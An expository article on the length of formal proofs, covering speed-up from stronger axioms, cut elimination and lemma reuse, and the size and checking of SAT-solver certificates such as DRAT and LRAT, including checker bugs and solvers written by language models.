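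Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove that, for some n, every sequence of n finite rooted trees in which the kth tree has at most k + 10 vertices contains a tree that embeds in a later one. A proof can fix a suitable n and check every such sequence, because there are only finitely many. But the shortest proof in PA has a length of at least a tower of a thousand 2s. The statement has a short proof in second-order arithmetic because it is a special case of Kruskal's theorem, which says that in every infinite sequence of finite trees, some tree embeds in a later one.

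So there are natural statements with enormous speed-up, at least between first- and second-order arithmetic. Fuchino (2018), in *Mathematics and Set Theory*, knew of no comparable example for two systems of set theory, and suspects that finding one may take a new method, just as independence proofs did before forcing was invented in the 1960s. Fuchino answers the charge that speed-up examples are artificial by pointing out that nobody can rule out the same behavior in a famous open problem, which might have a short proof from stronger axioms but only a proof too long to write down physically from the usual ones. Fuchino sees this as a positive reason to work with strong axioms despite the risk that they are inconsistent.

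The reply establishes a possibility but doesn't show how common it is. The historical cases Fuchino mentions are mild. Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős, for example, found elementary proofs of the prime number theorem long after other mathematicians had proved it by more powerful methods, and these elementary proofs are of manageable length. Pudlak says that for strong systems such as set theory, logicians can prove lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements. He considers it a very distant goal to prove that the four colour theorem has no short proof in set theory. Even a bound like that might be less informative than it sounds. If someone showed that P ≠ NP has no feasible proof in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), adding the axiom that ZF is consistent could still make a short proof possible.

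A theorem whose shortest proof is long isn't necessarily deep. Calude and Staiger build on a theorem by Juris Hartmanis about statements such as "this program never halts on this input". A simple program can recognise some infinite families of these statements as true, but their shortest proofs in a given formal system are as long as those of its hardest theorems.

### Paying for short proofs with trust

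A shorter proof from stronger axioms takes less time to read and usually less time to check, and the checker needs only one more entry in its list of axioms. But the new axiom becomes part of the trusted base. If it contradicts the old ones, every statement has a proof, and even a correct checker will accept those proofs.

Some new axioms require more trust than others. Anyone who believes that the axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers should also believe that they are consistent, so accepting Con(PA) requires very little extra trust. Set theorists also consider axioms that assert the existence of inaccessible or measurable cardinals, infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms can't prove they exist. Each of these axioms proves the consistency of the theories below it, and the case for believing it is correspondingly weaker.

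Long experience with an axiom gives only limited reassurance. PA plus the negation of Friedman's tree statement is inconsistent, but any derivation of a contradiction would yield a PA proof of the tree statement of about the same length. Every such proof is far too long for anyone to find, so nobody would find the contradiction either, even though the theory proves something false in one line.

Moving the new axiom into the theorem avoids changing the checker. One can turn a proof of B that uses the axiom A into a slightly longer proof of "if A, then B" that doesn't use it. For example, PA alone has a short proof of "if PA is consistent, then G". The saving is nearly the same, but the extra assumption is now part of the statement, so readers can decide whether to accept it and can see that the short proof establishes less than the long one.

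In some cases stronger axioms shorten proofs without adding any risk of contradiction. Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) extends ZF, taken here with the axiom of choice, by adding classes, which are collections that may be too large to be sets. GB proves exactly the same statements about sets as ZF, so if GB were inconsistent, ZF would be too. Let T be an exponential tower of n 2s. According to Pudlak, GB can prove that ZF has no proof of a contradiction with at most T symbols, using at most a constant times n² symbols, while every ZF proof of the same statement has at least T^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. To rely on the short proof, someone who trusts only ZF must also trust the theorem that GB proves nothing new about sets.

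Comparing the lengths of two proofs makes sense only if they use the same axioms. An AI prover that was free to add axioms could add the theorem itself and prove it in one line.

### Proving that a proof exists

Another way to avoid writing out a long proof is to prove that it exists. Let f be a fast-growing function that PA can prove to be defined for every n. Any proof of Con(f(n)) in PA has at least f(n)^δ symbols, for some fixed δ > 0. Yet Pudlak shows that PA can prove "PA proves Con(f(n))" in a number of symbols proportional to log n. The argument is that if PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, and if it is consistent, an exhaustive search will produce the proof.

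PA has a short proof that Con(f(n)) is provable in PA, so a person who trusts PA can conclude that Con(f(n)) is true. But PA has no short proof of "if PA proves Con(f(n)), then Con(f(n))", because combining the two would give a short proof of Con(f(n)), which doesn't exist. A checker that accepts a proof that a proof exists in place of the proof itself therefore relies on something beyond PA's short proofs.

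Löb's theorem, the general result about such steps, states that if PA proves "if PA proves S, then S", then PA proves S. The theorem doesn't limit the length of these proofs, but another version does. That version starts from a bounded form of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that there is a computable function F such that if a theory containing PA proves in n symbols that it has no proof of a contradiction in F(n) or fewer symbols, then the theory is inconsistent.

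The argument uses a program R that searches all proofs up to some length g(n), which is much larger than n. If R finds a proof that it will print something, it stops without printing, and if it finds a proof that it won't print anything, it prints something. In either case, simulating R within the theory would prove the opposite of what R found, which gives a contradiction of at most F(n) symbols if F(n) is much larger than 2 to the power g(n). If the theory has an n-symbol proof that no such contradiction exists, then it also has a proof, only slightly longer than n symbols, that R finds nothing and so prints nothing. But this proof is shorter than g(n), so R finds it and prints something, and the theory is inconsistent.

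The bounded form of Löb's theorem follows quickly. Suppose a theory T proves in n symbols that if S has a proof of at most F(n) symbols, then S is true. Extend T by adding the negation of S as an axiom. The extended theory proves, in about n symbols, that T has no proof of S that short, which amounts to proving that the extended theory itself has no short contradiction. The extended theory is therefore inconsistent, so T proves S. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) develops a rigorous version for systems with limited memory and processing speed, and applies it to agents that can write proofs about themselves and each other.

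Avoiding the search and counting symbols more carefully can replace the exponential F with something much smaller. The bound then depends mainly on how many symbols the theory needs to confirm that a given text of n symbols is a valid proof, which depends on the proof's format. If a step can use any earlier line, the checker has to look lines up, and checking may take on the order of n log n or n² operations. If each step can only combine neighbouring expressions, the proof is longer because it has to repeat earlier material, but a checker can probably work through it in linear time. If checking takes n² operations in the compact format and one operation per symbol in the repetitive one, a compact proof of 10,000 symbols takes as long to check as a repetitive proof of 100 million symbols.

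## How lemmas and sharing shorten proofs

Both new axioms and lemmas can shorten proofs, but only new axioms require extra trust. In first-order logic, lemmas can shorten a proof by more than any fixed tower of exponentials.

The notation Γ ⊢ A means that A follows from the assumptions Γ. The cut rule lets a proof establish a claim A and then use it. From Γ ⊢ A and Δ, A ⊢ C, we can infer Γ, Δ ⊢ C.

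In Lean, a `have` line is a cut. The proof of `two_doublings` contains the line `have h2 : P (1 + 1) := h 1 h1`, which proves P(1 + 1) and names the proof `h2`, and the next line uses it. As a proof term, this is `(fun h2 => h (1 + 1) h2) (h 1 h1)`, a function that takes a proof of P(1 + 1), applied to the proof `h 1 h1`. To remove the cut, we replace `h2` in the function's body with `h 1 h1`, which gives `h (1 + 1) (h 1 h1)`. If the body had used `h2` five times, we would have needed five copies of `h 1 h1`.

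Gentzen proved in 1935 that one can remove every cut from any LK proof. The usual procedure starts from the last steps of the two proofs joined by a cut on a formula A. If one of those steps has nothing to do with A, the procedure moves the cut above it. If that step has two premises that both rely on A, each premise gets its own cut and its own copy of the proof of A. Once both last steps concern A, and A is, for example, B → D, the procedure replaces the cut on A with cuts on B and D. B and D are simpler than A, so the process ends. A cut-free proof contains only parts of its final sequent, which *Making proofs without Modus Ponens* calls the subformula property. A program can therefore search for a cut-free proof by working backwards from the goal, without inventing lemmas.

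### The arithmetic of one lemma

Suppose the proof of a lemma has p nodes and the rest of the argument uses the lemma u times. Without the lemma, we write its proof u times, which takes u·p nodes. With it, we need p nodes for the proof, one to introduce the name and one for each use, or p + u + 1 in all. The lemma therefore saves

(u − 1)·p − (u + 1)

nodes, and Aryal counts it as worth keeping when this number is positive. For a lemma with a 100-node proof, the sums are as follows.

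| Uses | Nodes with the lemma | Nodes without it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 0 | −101 |
| 1 | 102 | 100 | −2 |
| 2 | 103 | 200 | 97 |
| 5 | 106 | 500 | 394 |
| 10 | 111 | 1,000 | 889 |

An unused lemma only lengthens a proof, and a lemma used once adds two nodes. Most lemmas inside mathlib's proofs are used only once, so they organise the argument without shortening it. A lemma used twice shortens the proof if its own proof has more than three nodes. In the formula, introducing the claim adds one node, however long its statement is. Symbol length also includes the statement, so a lemma with a long statement and a short proof can make the text longer.

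The savings multiply when lemmas build on one another. Suppose a fact has a ten-node proof, the proof of a second fact uses the first twice, the proof of a third uses the second twice, and so on for 20 rounds. If each round adds one node to combine the two uses, the proof with lemmas has 10 + 4·20 = 90 nodes. Without lemmas, it contains 2²⁰ copies of the original ten-node proof and has 11,534,335 nodes. According to Aryal, some proofs in mathlib consist of hundreds of nested cuts, and removing them would make the proofs between 2³⁰⁰ and 2⁴⁵⁰ times as large.

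A computer can get the same benefit without lemmas, because all those copies are identical. If the ten nodes of the original proof are all different, the DAG of the huge cut-free proof has 30 nodes. This is fewer than the 90 nodes of the proof with lemmas because pointers don't add to the DAG's node count, while the formula counts every name and every use.

### When copies are not quite identical

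Whether two parts of a proof count as identical depends on what the proof system records. *Investigations into the Complexity of Some Propositional Calculi* (D'Agostino, 1990) gives an example with four premises that cannot all be true: A ∨ B, A ∨ ¬B, ¬A ∨ C and ¬A ∨ ¬C. A cut-free proof starts by splitting the first premise into cases. If A holds, the last two premises give both C and ¬C. If B holds, the second premise gives A, and the proof has to refute A again.

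The second refutation repeats the first, except that every line also lists B, because a sequent lists all the assumptions in force. No two lines are the same, so the proof is no smaller as a DAG than as a tree. If B is dropped using a rule called thinning, the second refutation becomes identical to the first. Alternatively, with a cut, ¬A can be proved once and used in both cases. In Lean the problem would not arise in this form, since a proof term mentions only the assumptions it uses, so both refutations would be the same function from a proof of A to a contradiction.

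More premises of the form A ∨ Bᵢ add more repetitions, which can contain further repetitions. D'Agostino shows that cut-free methods can do worse than truth tables, which try every assignment of true and false. D'Agostino studies a system called KE, which avoids this redundancy by allowing cuts, but only on formulas that already occur inside the theorem. A program searching for a proof therefore still has only a limited stock of formulas to try.

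For some tautologies, removing cuts makes proofs exponentially longer. In propositional logic the increase is never more than exponential, because a cut-free proof can always go through all the cases, and there are at most exponentially many. With quantifiers, the increase can be more than exponential.

### Lemmas that cover many instances

Suppose a property I holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x. We want to prove that it holds of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Using the second premise at x and then at x + 1 gives a lemma, ∀x (I(x) → I(x + 2)). Using that lemma at x and at x + 2 gives ∀x (I(x) → I(x + 4)). After 20 such lemmas we have ∀x (I(x) → I(x + 2²⁰)), and setting x to 0 finishes the proof.

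A cut-free proof needs every one of the 1,048,576 instances I(0) → I(1), I(1) → I(2) and so on. If it left out I(k) → I(k + 1), we could interpret I as "is at most k". Everything the proof relied on would then be true and its conclusion false, which is impossible for a valid proof.

These instances are all different formulas, so storing repeated parts once saves none of them. Like the tree, the DAG of the cut-free proof has more than a million nodes. As in the earlier example, the short proof uses each lemma twice, but here at two different values of x. DAG size captures the reuse of one result in several places, but not the reuse of one argument for several values. Aryal notes that his measure of how far a proof could be compressed does not detect such general lemmas.

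Recovering a general lemma from a proof that lacks one is much harder than spotting identical parts. Running Gentzen's procedure backwards is impractical because at some points there are infinitely many candidates. Another option is to build reuse into the proof system. Finger's *DAG Sequent Proofs with a Substitution Rule* lets a proof derive a sequent once and then substitute other formulas into it. Together with DAG-shaped proofs, this gives a linear treatment of the pigeonhole principle (n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes).

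### From one exponential to a tower

The 20 lemmas about I save one exponential. To save more, we need lemmas about lemmas. Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, sets out the construction, whose basic idea goes back to Gentzen. Let φ₁(x) be the formula

∀y (I(y) → I(y + 2ˣ)),

which says that from any number with the property we can jump ahead by 2ˣ. The second premise is φ₁(0), a jump of 1. Two jumps of 2ˣ make one jump of 2ˣ⁺¹, so φ₁(x) implies φ₁(x + 1). This means that φ₁ satisfies the same two conditions that we assumed about I, and we can repeat the construction with φ₁ in place of I. Define φ₂(x) as ∀y (φ₁(y) → φ₁(y + 2ˣ)), define φ₃ from φ₂ in the same way, and so on. All of these formulas hold at 0. Setting y to 0 also shows that φ₂(x) implies φ₁(2ˣ), that φ₃(x) implies φ₂(2ˣ), and so on down the line.

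Starting from φ₆(0), we therefore get φ₅(1), φ₄(2), φ₃(4), φ₂(16), φ₁(65,536) and finally I(2⁶⁵⁵³⁶). Every further level adds another 2 to the tower. The argument about missing instances still applies, so a cut-free proof needs at least 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ instances of the second premise.

The symbol count still grows exponentially if the formulas are written out in full, because each φ contains the previous one twice and φₙ therefore contains I about 2ⁿ times. Buss notes that one can replace these formulas with equivalent ones whose length is polynomial in n, or even linear. The whole proof then has polynomial length, while the cut-free proof is at least as large as a tower whose height grows with n, so no tower of fixed height can bound the size of a cut-free proof in terms of the original. Buss credits the original results of this kind to Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov.

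The height of the tower depends on how complicated the lemmas are. Let d be the depth of the most deeply nested cut formula in a proof, and let h be the length of the proof's longest branch, ignoring bookkeeping steps. Removing the cuts gives a proof no larger than a tower of d + 1 twos with h on top. Orevkov's examples require a tower of height about d/4, and Philipp Gerhardy later raised this lower bound to about d/2. Buss found examples that require a height of d minus a constant, which nearly matches the upper bound and refutes a published claim that d/2 was enough.

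Removing complicated lemmas lengthens a proof more because it creates new cuts. If a lemma states a plain fact, we just copy its proof to wherever it is used. If it states A → B, its proof is a function from proofs of A to proofs of B. A copy of that function may be applied to a proof of A, creating a new cut on A that we have to remove by more copying. When A is itself an implication, removing that cut can create others. Aryal measures a lemma's complexity by its rank, which counts how deeply implications nest on the left of other implications. Plain facts have rank 0, φ₁ has rank 1, and each later φ has a rank one higher than the last. Removing cuts of rank 0 increases the proof's length by at most a single exponential.

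### Boolos's example

The point also has short examples, which are closer than towers to proofs a person would write. In *Don't eliminate cut*, Boolos (1984) gives a simple first-order formula H and compares two ways of deriving it. The first, the tableau method, is a systematic case analysis often used in logic teaching and closely related to cut-free systems. The second is natural deduction, where conclusions already reached can be used later in the proof.

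*Don't eliminate cut* compares two derivations of H, an ordinary valid formula that both tableaux and natural deduction can derive in principle. The tableau derivation would have more than 2¹²⁸ characters, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, while the natural deduction has fewer than 3,280. Reading the tableau derivation at six billion characters a second would take more than 10²¹ years. The natural deduction is shorter because modus ponens lets it use an earlier result without deriving it again.

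Friedman gives a comparable example in a discussion to which Heck replies in *Explosion and Cut Required* (2022). The theorem is that induction for a property holds up to a tower of eight 2s. Friedman estimates that a proof with lemmas would take perhaps ten pages of normal mathematical text, and says that a cut-free proof would not fit into the solar system. He considers it an open problem to find a familiar mathematical theorem with a provable gap of this kind. Consistent with this, none of the libraries Aryal measured comes close to Boolos's extreme.

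First-order lemmas also have limits. In a later paper, *A Curious Inference*, Boolos replaced the tower with a function f that grows much faster. It satisfies f(n, 1) = 2, f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2 and f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)). The premises are that a property D holds of 1 and that it holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x. The conclusion is that D holds of f(5, 5). Even f(5, 3) is a tower of 65,536 2s. A cut-free proof has to reach f(5, 5) one number at a time. Lemmas can shorten that proof by at most a tower of 2s whose height is roughly the length of the shortened proof. Because f(5, 5) is so large, the shortened proof would still be far too long to write down.

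According to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), first-order logic cannot express the lemma that would help, because the lemma quantifies over properties. Boolos wrote out a short proof in second-order logic, which can express it. According to Heck, Boolos used the example to argue that a proper formalisation of ordinary mathematical reasoning has to be second-order. Heck concludes only that if speed-up is a good argument for a logic, then there is a good argument for second-order logic. The 2026 work also notes that the calculi behind most automated provers are cut-free in the relevant sense, so limits on cut-free proofs affect real software.

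### Checkers with and without a memory

Tree size predicts a checker's work if the checker goes through the proof node by node and keeps no record of what it has checked. If it stores each result and looks it up when the same part recurs, DAG size predicts its work instead.

For the 20 nested facts, the checkers with and without memory do about the same amount of work if the proof keeps its lemmas, because the lemmas already prevent repetition. If the lemmas are removed, the checker without memory visits 11,534,335 nodes, while the one with memory visits 30 and also does the lookups. For the 20 general lemmas about I, memory makes little difference, because both checkers are quick with the lemmas and both have to check more than a million instances without them.

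Memory can also matter a great deal outside constructed examples, as in mathlib's proof that the Cartan matrix of E₈, a matrix of integers, has determinant 1. Aryal found that this proof has 561,653 nodes as a tree with all cuts removed, and that the lemmas its author wrote save nothing, because a tactic wrote out the same subproof many times. Naming the repeated parts wherever that shortens the proof would reduce it to 21,052 nodes, and its DAG has 8,156. A checker without a memory would therefore have about 69 times as many nodes to check as one with a memory.

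Such a checker can reuse a result only where the assumptions behind it are the same. Two subproofs can look identical but depend on different local variables with the same name, so a checker that matched them by appearance alone could accept a false theorem. Aryal therefore treats them as one only if those variables were introduced at the same place in the proof.

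## Certificates from automated solvers: longer files that check faster

A shorter proof can take longer to check. Redundant information helps the programs that check the output of SAT solvers. It can more than double the size of a file, but in one test it made checking over a hundred times faster.

A SAT solver looks for truth values of variables that make a propositional formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins literals with "or". A literal is a variable x or its negation ¬x, and the formula is true when every clause contains a true literal. If the solver finds suitable values, they are a certificate that anyone can check by substitution. If none exist, the formula is unsatisfiable, and the usual certificate is a refutation, a formal proof that the clauses contradict each other.

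Refutations can be much larger than satisfying values. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks how far one can divide the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on into two groups so that neither group contains a, b and c with a² + b² = c². *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that this is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. A computer can check a suitable division of the first 7,824 numbers in a second, but the refutation for 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes.

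### Resolution and the pigeonhole principle

Resolution is a proof system with a single rule. From one clause that contains x and another that contains ¬x, it derives the clause made up of all their other literals. This is a cut in which the intermediate claim is a single variable. Here is a refutation of four clauses:

```
1.  x or y
2.  x or not y
3.  not x or y
4.  not x or not y
5.  x                (from 1 and 2)
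6.  not x            (from 3 and 4)
7.  empty clause     (from 5 and 6)
```

The empty clause has no literals, so nothing can make it true, and the first four clauses cannot all be true together.

The minimum length of a refutation depends on the rules it may use. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle for n + 1 pigeons and n holes. One clause for each pigeon requires it to have a hole, and one clause for each hole and each pair of pigeons forbids the pair from sharing that hole. For 100 holes, this gives 505,101 clauses. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that, for large enough n, every resolution refutation of these clauses contains at least cⁿ clauses, where c is a constant greater than 1. A better solver or checker cannot avoid this bound.

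Extended resolution, due to Grigori Tseitin, also allows a refutation to introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for a formula such as a ∧ b. In 1976, Stephen Cook used such abbreviations to refute the pigeonhole clauses in at most a constant times n⁴ steps. Cook's proof removes one pigeon and one hole at a time. It introduces the variables

q(i, j) = p(i, j) ∨ (p(i, n) ∧ p(n + 1, j)),

which mean that pigeon i is already in hole j, or that it is in the last hole and the last pigeon is in hole j. In effect, the last pigeon leaves and whichever pigeon was in the last hole takes its place. From the clauses about p, one can derive the same clauses about q for n pigeons and n − 1 holes. Repeating this leads to two pigeons and one hole, where the contradiction is immediate. For 100 holes, the proof needs 333,300 new variables, which is a manageable number for a computer.

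### One clause in two formats

Most SAT solvers assign values to variables until some clause becomes false, then record a new clause that rules out the combination responsible. These learned clauses, listed in order and ending with the empty clause, make up most of a DRAT file, the standard certificate of unsatisfiability. (DRAT stands for "deletion resolution asymmetric tautology".)

A DRAT file does not include the reason for a learned clause, so the checker has to find one by unit propagation. It first sets every literal in the new clause to false. It then looks for a clause in which all literals but one are false, makes the remaining literal true, and repeats this until every literal of some clause is false. This contradiction shows that the new clause follows from the earlier ones.

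The LRAT format adds hints to DRAT, listing the clauses the checker should use, in order. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) introduced LRAT with an example of eight clauses over four variables. Both formats write the third variable as 3 and its negation as -3, and end each list with 0.

```
clause 1:   1  2 -3        clause 5:  -1 -3 -4
clause 2:  -1 -2  3        clause 6:   1  3  4
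clause 3:   2  3 -4        clause 7:  -1  2  4
clause 4:  -2 -3  4        clause 8:   1 -2 -4

DRAT line:  1 2 0
LRAT line:  9 1 2 0 1 6 3 0
```

Both lines add the clause "1 or 2". A simple DRAT checker sets variables 1 and 2 to false and goes through the list. Clause 1 forces variable 3 to be false, and clause 3 then forces variable 4 to be false. Clauses 2, 4 and 5 are already true. Every literal in clause 6 is now false, so the check succeeds. The checker looked at six clauses but needed only 1, 3 and 6.

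The LRAT line has eight numbers instead of three. It gives the new clause the number 9 and, after the first 0, lists the hints 1, 6 and 3. Clause 1 forces variable 3 to be false, clause 6 forces variable 4 to be true, and every literal in clause 3 is then false. The checker looks at only these three clauses, however many clauses the formula has.

In a large proof, confirming one DRAT line can require propagating thousands of literals. Practical checkers avoid rereading the whole formula by keeping pointers from literals to the clauses that may need rechecking. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, 2016) says that these pointers are hard to reproduce in the programming style of most proof assistants, which makes a fast DRAT checker difficult to verify. Hints make the pointers unnecessary, and the same paper prints a complete checker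 for GRIT, a forerunner of LRAT, in 25 lines of Python.

Deletion lines also make a file longer but faster to check. They remove clauses that later steps don't use, which saves memory and, in DRAT, shortens the search. In the GRIT experiments, deletion alone made the verified checker more than ten times faster on the larger proofs.

DRAT and LRAT also allow some clauses that don't follow from the earlier ones, as long as adding them cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Suppose some values make all the earlier clauses true and the new clause C false. We can make C true by flipping one of its literals, l. Only clauses that contain ¬l could then become false. For each of them, the checker uses unit propagation to confirm that a literal other than ¬l is true whenever C is false. The new values therefore satisfy all the earlier clauses as well as C.

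This rule allows a proof to define new variables, so DRAT is as powerful as extended resolution, up to a polynomial factor, as Heule and colleagues point out. The pigeonhole clauses therefore have short DRAT refutations, although a solver still has to find them. Checking a DRAT refutation takes at most cubic time, which satisfies Cook and Reckhow's definition of a proof system but doesn't guarantee that a 200-terabyte file can be checked in practice.

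### What the hints cost

The program drat-trim checks a DRAT file by searching for the reasons, and it can write down the ones it finds as hints. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues used a modified version to add GRIT hints to refutations of 280 formulas from SAT competitions. A checker written in C then took 843.64 seconds to check all 280 refutations, while drat-trim took 109,214 seconds to check them without hints, or 129 times as long.

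The comparison leaves out the time needed to add the hints, which is about as long as an ordinary check with drat-trim. The search still has to be done, but only once, and nobody has to trust the program that does it, because a wrong hint can only make the later check fail. Proof-carrying code uses hints for the same reason.

The simpler checking procedure also made it practical to prove a checker correct. The GRIT team wrote one in the proof assistant Coq, proved that it accepts only refutations of unsatisfiable formulas, and extracted an executable program from it. The program finished 260 of the 280 proofs within the limit of 20,000 seconds per proof. On those, adding hints and running the verified checker took 2.8 times as long as running drat-trim alone. When the team replaced the verified code for handling sets with the programming language's own library, the program finished all 280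 and the total time fell to 1.75 times that of drat-trim, but the library then had to be trusted as well.

### Proofs of hundreds of terabytes

To solve the Pythagorean triples problem, Heule and colleagues used one variable for each number, to represent the number's group, and two clauses for each triple. They split the search into a million cases and produced a refutation of each and a proof that the cases cover every possibility.

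*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) applied the method to a harder problem, finding the largest n for which the numbers from 1 to n can be coloured with five colours without giving a, b and a + b the same colour. The answer is 160. A solver can find a suitable colouring for 160 in less than a minute, but proving that none exists for 161 took 14 years of processor time, run in parallel in under three days.

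The table gives processor time in years. The second row reports a repetition by the GRIT team, which reused the original division into cases, so its solving time excludes the work of making that division.

| Proof | Solving | Adding hints | Final check | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples, DRAT | 4.0 | none | 1.8 | almost 200 TB |
| Pythagorean triples, GRIT, verified checker | 1.4 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 175 TB, or 389 TB with hints |
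| Schur number five, LRAT, verified checker | 14 | 20.5 | 15.6 | 880 TB, or 2,180 TB with hints (both compressed) |

For Schur number five, adding the hints to the smaller file took longer than checking the larger one, even though the checker was verified and the program that added the hints was not. The compressed sizes understate how much the hints added, because compression reduces DRAT files for these problems to about 45% of their size and LRAT files to about 30%. These ratios imply uncompressed sizes of roughly 2 petabytes without hints and 7.3 petabytes with them.

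The final check in the second row took so long because of the checker as well as the proof. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later ran two verified LRAT checkers on the part of the Pythagorean proof that simplifies the original formula, a step that adds 68,667 clauses. The checker built in Coq took 8 minutes and 25 seconds, including about 15 seconds for an additional test, while the one built in ACL2, another proof assistant, took less than 9 seconds.

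Leaving more work to whoever checks a certificate can also make it smaller. The Pythagorean proof took up 14 terabytes even after compression, so Heule and colleagues published only 68 gigabytes of data describing the cases. Checking the result takes about 13,000 processor hours to regenerate the proof and another 16,000 to check it.

Newer solvers avoid both the conversion and the storage. CaDiCaL can write LRAT directly while it searches. *Happy Ending* (2024) proves that any 30 points in the plane with no three on a line include the corners of an empty hexagon. It sent CaDiCaL's LRAT output straight to the verified checker cake_lpr, with little effect on speed.

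Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, repeated the hexagon computation and turned its certificates into a Lean theorem. The certificates totalled 174 terabytes. The checker's memory use depends on how many clauses are active at once, and checking one certificate of about 500 gigabytes took less than 4 gigabytes of memory. But none of the certificates was stored on disk, so checking the result again means solving the problem again.

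Szeider's tool, which imports certificates into Lean, needed about 15 times as much processor time on a 276-megabyte test file as lrat_isa, the fastest verified checker in the comparison. Once imported, the result can be used as a lemma in other Lean proofs. Compiled code runs the verified checker, and Lean records the outcome as an axiom without repeating the check in its kernel, so relying on the result also means trusting Lean's compiler and runtime.

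### Bugs in the checkers

Several widely used checkers are unverified, and some accept false proofs. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, reports that lrat-check accepts a proof consisting only of the empty clause, with no hints, even when the formula is satisfiable. The program drat-trim reads the literal -010 as octal, which turns it into -8, so it accepts a one-line refutation of a formula stating that variable 8 is true and variable 10 is false.

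Philipp had AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, write two new LRAT checkers and prove them correct. The faster one matched lrat-trim, the fastest unverified checker in the comparison, when both used one thread, and took 0.38 times as long with eight. On smaller proofs it was about eight times faster than cake_lpr, another verified checker. These are rough figures from a laptop that was also doing other work. The correctness proof of cake_lpr also covers its machine code, whereas users of the new checker must also trust the Rust compiler.

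### Certificates that can count

Pseudo-Boolean proofs use inequalities such as 2x + y + z ≥ 2, where each variable is 0 or 1. Their main proof system, cutting planes, lets us add inequalities, multiply them, and divide them with rounding. For three pigeons and one hole, the clauses become p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1, p₁ + p₃ ≤ 1 and p₂ + p₃ ≤ 1. Adding them gives 2(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 gives p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≤ 3/2, and because the left side is a whole number, we can round the right side down to get p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≤ 1.

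Similar steps show that each hole contains at most one pigeon, however many pigeons there are, so n holes contain at most n pigeons. Adding the clauses stating that every pigeon has a hole gives a total of at least n + 1, which is a contradiction. The refutation has polynomial size and needs no new variables.

*PBLean* (2026) notes that resolution-based formats cannot express such steps efficiently. The VeriPB format records them directly. *Certifying MIP-based Presolve Reductions for 0-1 Integer Linear Programs* (2024) explains that VeriPB also has a rule for adding constraints that don't follow from the earlier ones, as long as they change neither whether the problem has a solution nor the best value a solution can reach. CakePB is a verified standalone checker for VeriPB proofs, and *PBLean* provides another that produces Lean theorems.

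Because the constraints can include costs, these certificates can also show that a solution is the best possible. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) uses them to certify that a planning task has no lower-cost plan, with a check that runs in polynomial time.

### Solvers written by language models

Certificates remove the need to trust a solver's code, so researchers can let language models rewrite solvers freely and discard the versions that fail. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes a system that does this for the rules guiding a solver's search. The system discards a version if drat-trim rejects any of its refutations, so bugs in drat-trim matter here too.

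In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had language models modify entire solvers of tens of thousands of lines of code. They started from five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition and ran 70 rounds of changes, using only the 2024 problems for feedback. The best new version solved 347 problems from the 2025 competition, while that year's winner solved 334 on the same hardware. Automatic checks removed four versions that failed tests of their answers or proofs and eleven that crashed on some problems.

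Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, asked a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to write solvers from scratch for each of 189 families of formulas, at an average cost of $37 per solver. Many of these solvers identify the problem the clauses came from. One recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and refutes them by showing that there are more rooks than rows. A general-purpose solver that the team built from over a hundred early specialised solvers won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition.

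For each family, Green and colleagues compared the new solver with whichever of four past competition winners did best on the training problems. They scored each solver by its average running time, counting a failure as twice the time limit. The new solvers' scores were 12 times better on average, but only 5 times better when checking time was included for both sides.

The effect of including checking time varied widely between problem families. On one family of parity problems, the new solver's advantage stayed at about 323,000-fold. On another family, called purdominstances, it went from 917 times better to about 3.6 times worse, because it quickly generated proofs that were slow to check. A developer who measured only solving time would have chosen the wrong solver for that family. Green and colleagues expect checking time to become the bottleneck as solvers use more expressive kinds of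 reasoning, and suggest looking for proof formats in which such solvers could supply hints.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate supports one answer to one formula, and doesn't show that the solver is correct in general. When Green and colleagues ran their solvers on families they were not written for, the checkers rejected answers in seven combinations of solver and family. In six of these, the answers were correct and the fault lay in an unverified program that prepares proofs for the verified checker. The seventh exposed a bug in a solver for circuit-routing problems, which lost a minus sign when the sign fell at the end of a 64-kilobyte block of input. This could only happen in a very long clause, so the solver could have produced any number of valid certificates before anyone noticed.

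A certificate also doesn't show that the formula expresses the intended problem. For Schur number five, the only unverified step was the program that writes the original clauses, which is about a dozen lines of C and which Heule considered simple enough to leave unchecked. A 35-megabyte part of the certificate covers the more error-prone changes that stop the solver from trying the same colouring with the colours swapped.

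*The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) argues that it is impossible to guarantee formally that an encoding is correct. Szeider shows how to reduce what has to be taken on trust by writing the encoding program in Lean and proving that if the program's output is unsatisfiable, the mathematical claim is true. An error in the encoding then makes that proof fail, and a person only has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the intended claim.

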